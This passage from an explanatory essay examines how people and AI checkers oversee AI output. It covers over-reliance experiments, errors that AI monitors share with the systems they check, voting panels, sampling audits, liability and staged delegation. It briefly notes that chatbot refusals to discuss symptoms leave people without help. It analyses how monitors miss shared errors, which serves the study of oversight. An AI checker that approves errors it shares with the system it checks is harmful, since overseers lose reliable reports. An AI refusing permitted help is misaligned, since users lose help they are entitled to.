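People agreed with the wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Links moved agreement in the right direction in both columns, while explanations mostly made people agree more. When answers came with an explanation, as chatbots' answers usually do, links lowered agreement with wrong answers by only about six points. Most participants never opened a link. Without an explanation, links raised the average time spent on a wrong answer from 53 seconds to 83, and people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

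Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at just under half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. They could catch this kind of error with their own arithmetic, much as English speakers could judge a Spanish translation from a table of questions and answers.

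Telling people how sure the AI is gives them another statement they can't check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people an AI's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other three saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on doubtful words. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

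The shading made people agree with the AI more often (73% against 67%). Scores for each step made them check less. They opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the AI's estimates were overconfident. The answers came from a small, older model. A model whose confidence matched its accuracy could help more by showing people where to check.

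Prompts to think first have not clearly done better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people were asked about hidden assumptions in the plan, some were asked what would happen if a key step changed, some got both prompts, and some got neither. According to the paper's summary, the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most, but the difference was significant only when compared with the other prompt, not with no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who got the assumptions prompt were less likely to give accurate feedback than those who got none. People rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but getting both didn't make them significantly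 more accurate.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a permanent disclaimer made people better at judging when to follow an AI on logic problems from a law-school entrance test. Neither highlighting uncertain words nor hinting at the answer without stating it had a significant benefit of this kind. None of the three helped when people estimated numbers from images. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the experiment, some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, also finds mixed results, with several aids having no effect or a harmful one.

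### Using AI to check AI

An AI checker is cheap and doesn't get tired, so it could read everything. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a second AI misses 20% of the errors. Then 20 wrong answers go undetected, or 2% of the total. But if the second AI tends to make the same mistakes as the first and misses 60% of the errors, 60 go undetected, or 6%.

The company using the checker might not notice the difference. Suppose each checker also flags 90 of the 900 correct answers by mistake. A person would have 170 flagged answers to review with the good checker and 130 with the bad one. Both are far fewer than 1,000, so the AI adds to oversight capacity either way. But the bad checker creates less work and seems to find fewer problems, which the company could easily take as good news.

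Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how shared mistakes add up. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

chance that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and 5% if the better model's errors were all shared. At a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured in the written answers of 15 models, the figure would be 2.1%, four times what independence would give.

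Using a checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between model families than within one. But when they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

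Better models may also make less independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. A more accurate checker may still let fewer errors through, because it makes fewer mistakes in total.

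The same problem limits voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4%, but the vote couldn't show which one to believe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to work out how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

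independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The judges had to say how two sentences were logically related, and their answers were scored against the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

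A vote among models can't correct a mistake they all make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, though newer models would presumably solve some of these. Forecasts are also hard to check, because outcomes can take years to arrive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Asking three chatbots about a pension fund may therefore be little better than asking one.

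Consulting a second AI also seems to help people least when the first one is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted more AI tools were more accurate when the first chatbot was right, but not detectably more accurate when it was wrong. This could be because the other tools often repeated the mistake, but we can't tell whether they did, since the browser extension recorded only which pages people opened, not what they read there.

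These measurements support Catalini and colleagues' worry about shared blind spots. The overlap is incomplete, so a second AI should still catch some errors, but its approval is not an independent opinion.

Checkers can be more independent if they have something outside the models to check against. An AI that runs a program, looks up a legal citation or compares an answer with a key relies less on its own knowledge. Contradictions can also reveal shared errors. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, there is no contradiction to distinguish them from two models that are right.

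### Checking samples and systems

A person can learn a lot about a large body of work by checking a random sample. Suppose 1% of the letters from a translation system contain a serious error. The chance that 300 random letters contain none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a bilingual checker who reads them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes a letter, this takes her 50 hours. That is far too long for Ruth, but a company with millions of users could easily pay someone to do it.

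Finding rare errors requires much larger samples. If one letter in 10,000 contains a disastrous mistake, checking 300 letters gives only a 3% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires checking about 30,000.

A sample can miss errors that come in clusters, even when they are common. Suppose the system handles letters in batches of 100, and one batch in 100 is entirely wrong because of a faulty update. The error rate is still 1%. But if the checker reads 300 letters from just three batches, her chance of finding an error is 3% instead of 95%. Sampling from every batch solves this, unless the faulty update arrives after she has finished.

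Errors may also cluster in one kind of letter. Suppose the system mistranslates all medical instructions, which appear in one letter in 200. A random sample of 300 letters would have a 22% chance of including none of these. A separate sample of medical letters would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of taking it.

Checkers miss errors too. If the bilingual checker notices only 60% of wrong letters, her chance of finding at least one in the original sample falls from 95% to 84%. The company can measure how many she catches by planting errors. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors and eight real ones, she is probably catching about 80%, and the sample probably contained about ten real errors. Both estimates will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

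Testing each question only once can make a system look more reliable than it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When passing a group required answering all four variants correctly four times each, those five models passed 86% of the groups on average.

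The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries and passed 92.4% of the groups. It would have passed only about 70% if its errors had been random, so they must have been concentrated on particular questions. How a model did on close variants of a question was a poor guide to whether it would fail that question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but very few failed the other three. Someone who tests an AI on one question could easily be wrong to trust it with a similar one.

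These failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which wouldn't affect Ruth's letter. People got about 91% right when they tried one question from each group, but nobody tested whether they were consistent. The results are a reason to repeat tests before relying on a system, but they don't show that people are more reliable.

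### Making someone responsible

Ruth can't make a company sample its translations, but liability could give the company a reason to, and so create demand for better checks. The firm discussed earlier has an agent that saves it £30 a job but does £60 of damage on average, of which the firm pays for only £6. A check that costs £5 a job and prevents 70% of the damage would save the firm only £4.20, so the firm wouldn't buy it. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, the same check would save it £42 and turn a loss of £30 a job into a gain of £7.

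Insurance can have a similar effect if careless firms pay higher premiums, because the insurer then has to find out how often each firm's AI fails. Compulsory insurance would also cover firms that might go bankrupt before paying for the harm. Neither remedy works well where nobody can prove that the AI's work was bad, as with much pension advice. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to treat reliable reference data and checking tools as public goods, which would help smaller firms that can't afford to build their own.

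Professional sign-off makes a named person responsible for AI work but doesn't give them more time to check it. A doctor who has to approve 300 AI-written notes in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control" for the number of agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. A sign-off rule that doesn't account for this limit may do more to assign blame than to catch mistakes.

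The evidence on whether required review catches errors is not encouraging. Lawyers are already responsible for what they file, yet more than 800 of the court decisions about AI-invented material involve them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on greenhouse gas figures, the participants' only job was to review, and they accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they reported. Requiring reviewers to justify every rejection in writing might have the same effect. Still, nobody counts the errors that lawyers catch before filing, so required review may work better than the visible failures suggest.

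The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so an organisation could appoint a qualified person without knowing whether the oversight works.

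The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date for a particular system depends on what became of that proposal, which readers can check in the current text of the Act.

Outside auditors could check whether a company tests its AI properly, but until someone sets standards for that testing, they will have to decide for themselves what counts as good enough. Such an audit also wouldn't show whether Ruth's letter was correct, though it could show whether anyone was testing the system that translated it.

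### Delegating less until checks exist

Banning AI work that nobody can check would prevent errors, but it would also take away a lot of useful help. Suppose 100 people want translations they can't check. The AI would get 95 right, each worth £20, and five wrong, each doing £200 of harm. Banning the translations would prevent £1,000 of harm but cost £1,900 in lost benefits. If each mistake did £500 of harm, as it might in a tenancy agreement, the ban would prevent £2,500 of harm and be worth its cost.

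Applying this reasoning requires knowing the error rate, and a complete ban would make it harder to find out. Allowing some uses before others avoids this problem. California's permits for driverless cars, for example, each cover only particular kinds of road. Similarly, a translation company could offer its system for ordinary letters but require a bilingual reader for contracts until it had checked a large sample of translated contracts.

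Limits on what an AI can do by itself usually harm users less than limits on what it can say. If an agent prepares a bank transfer and waits for approval, the user loses a few seconds but can check the amount and the recipient. A chatbot that refuses to discuss symptoms may leave someone who can't afford a doctor with no help.

The case for a limit is strongest when a mistake could do serious and permanent harm and people have a reasonable alternative. If Ruth took blood-pressure tablets, for example, a rule could require an AI to ask the prescribing doctor before changing the dose. Her letter to Budapest needs no such rule, since a mistake in it is unlikely to do lasting harm.
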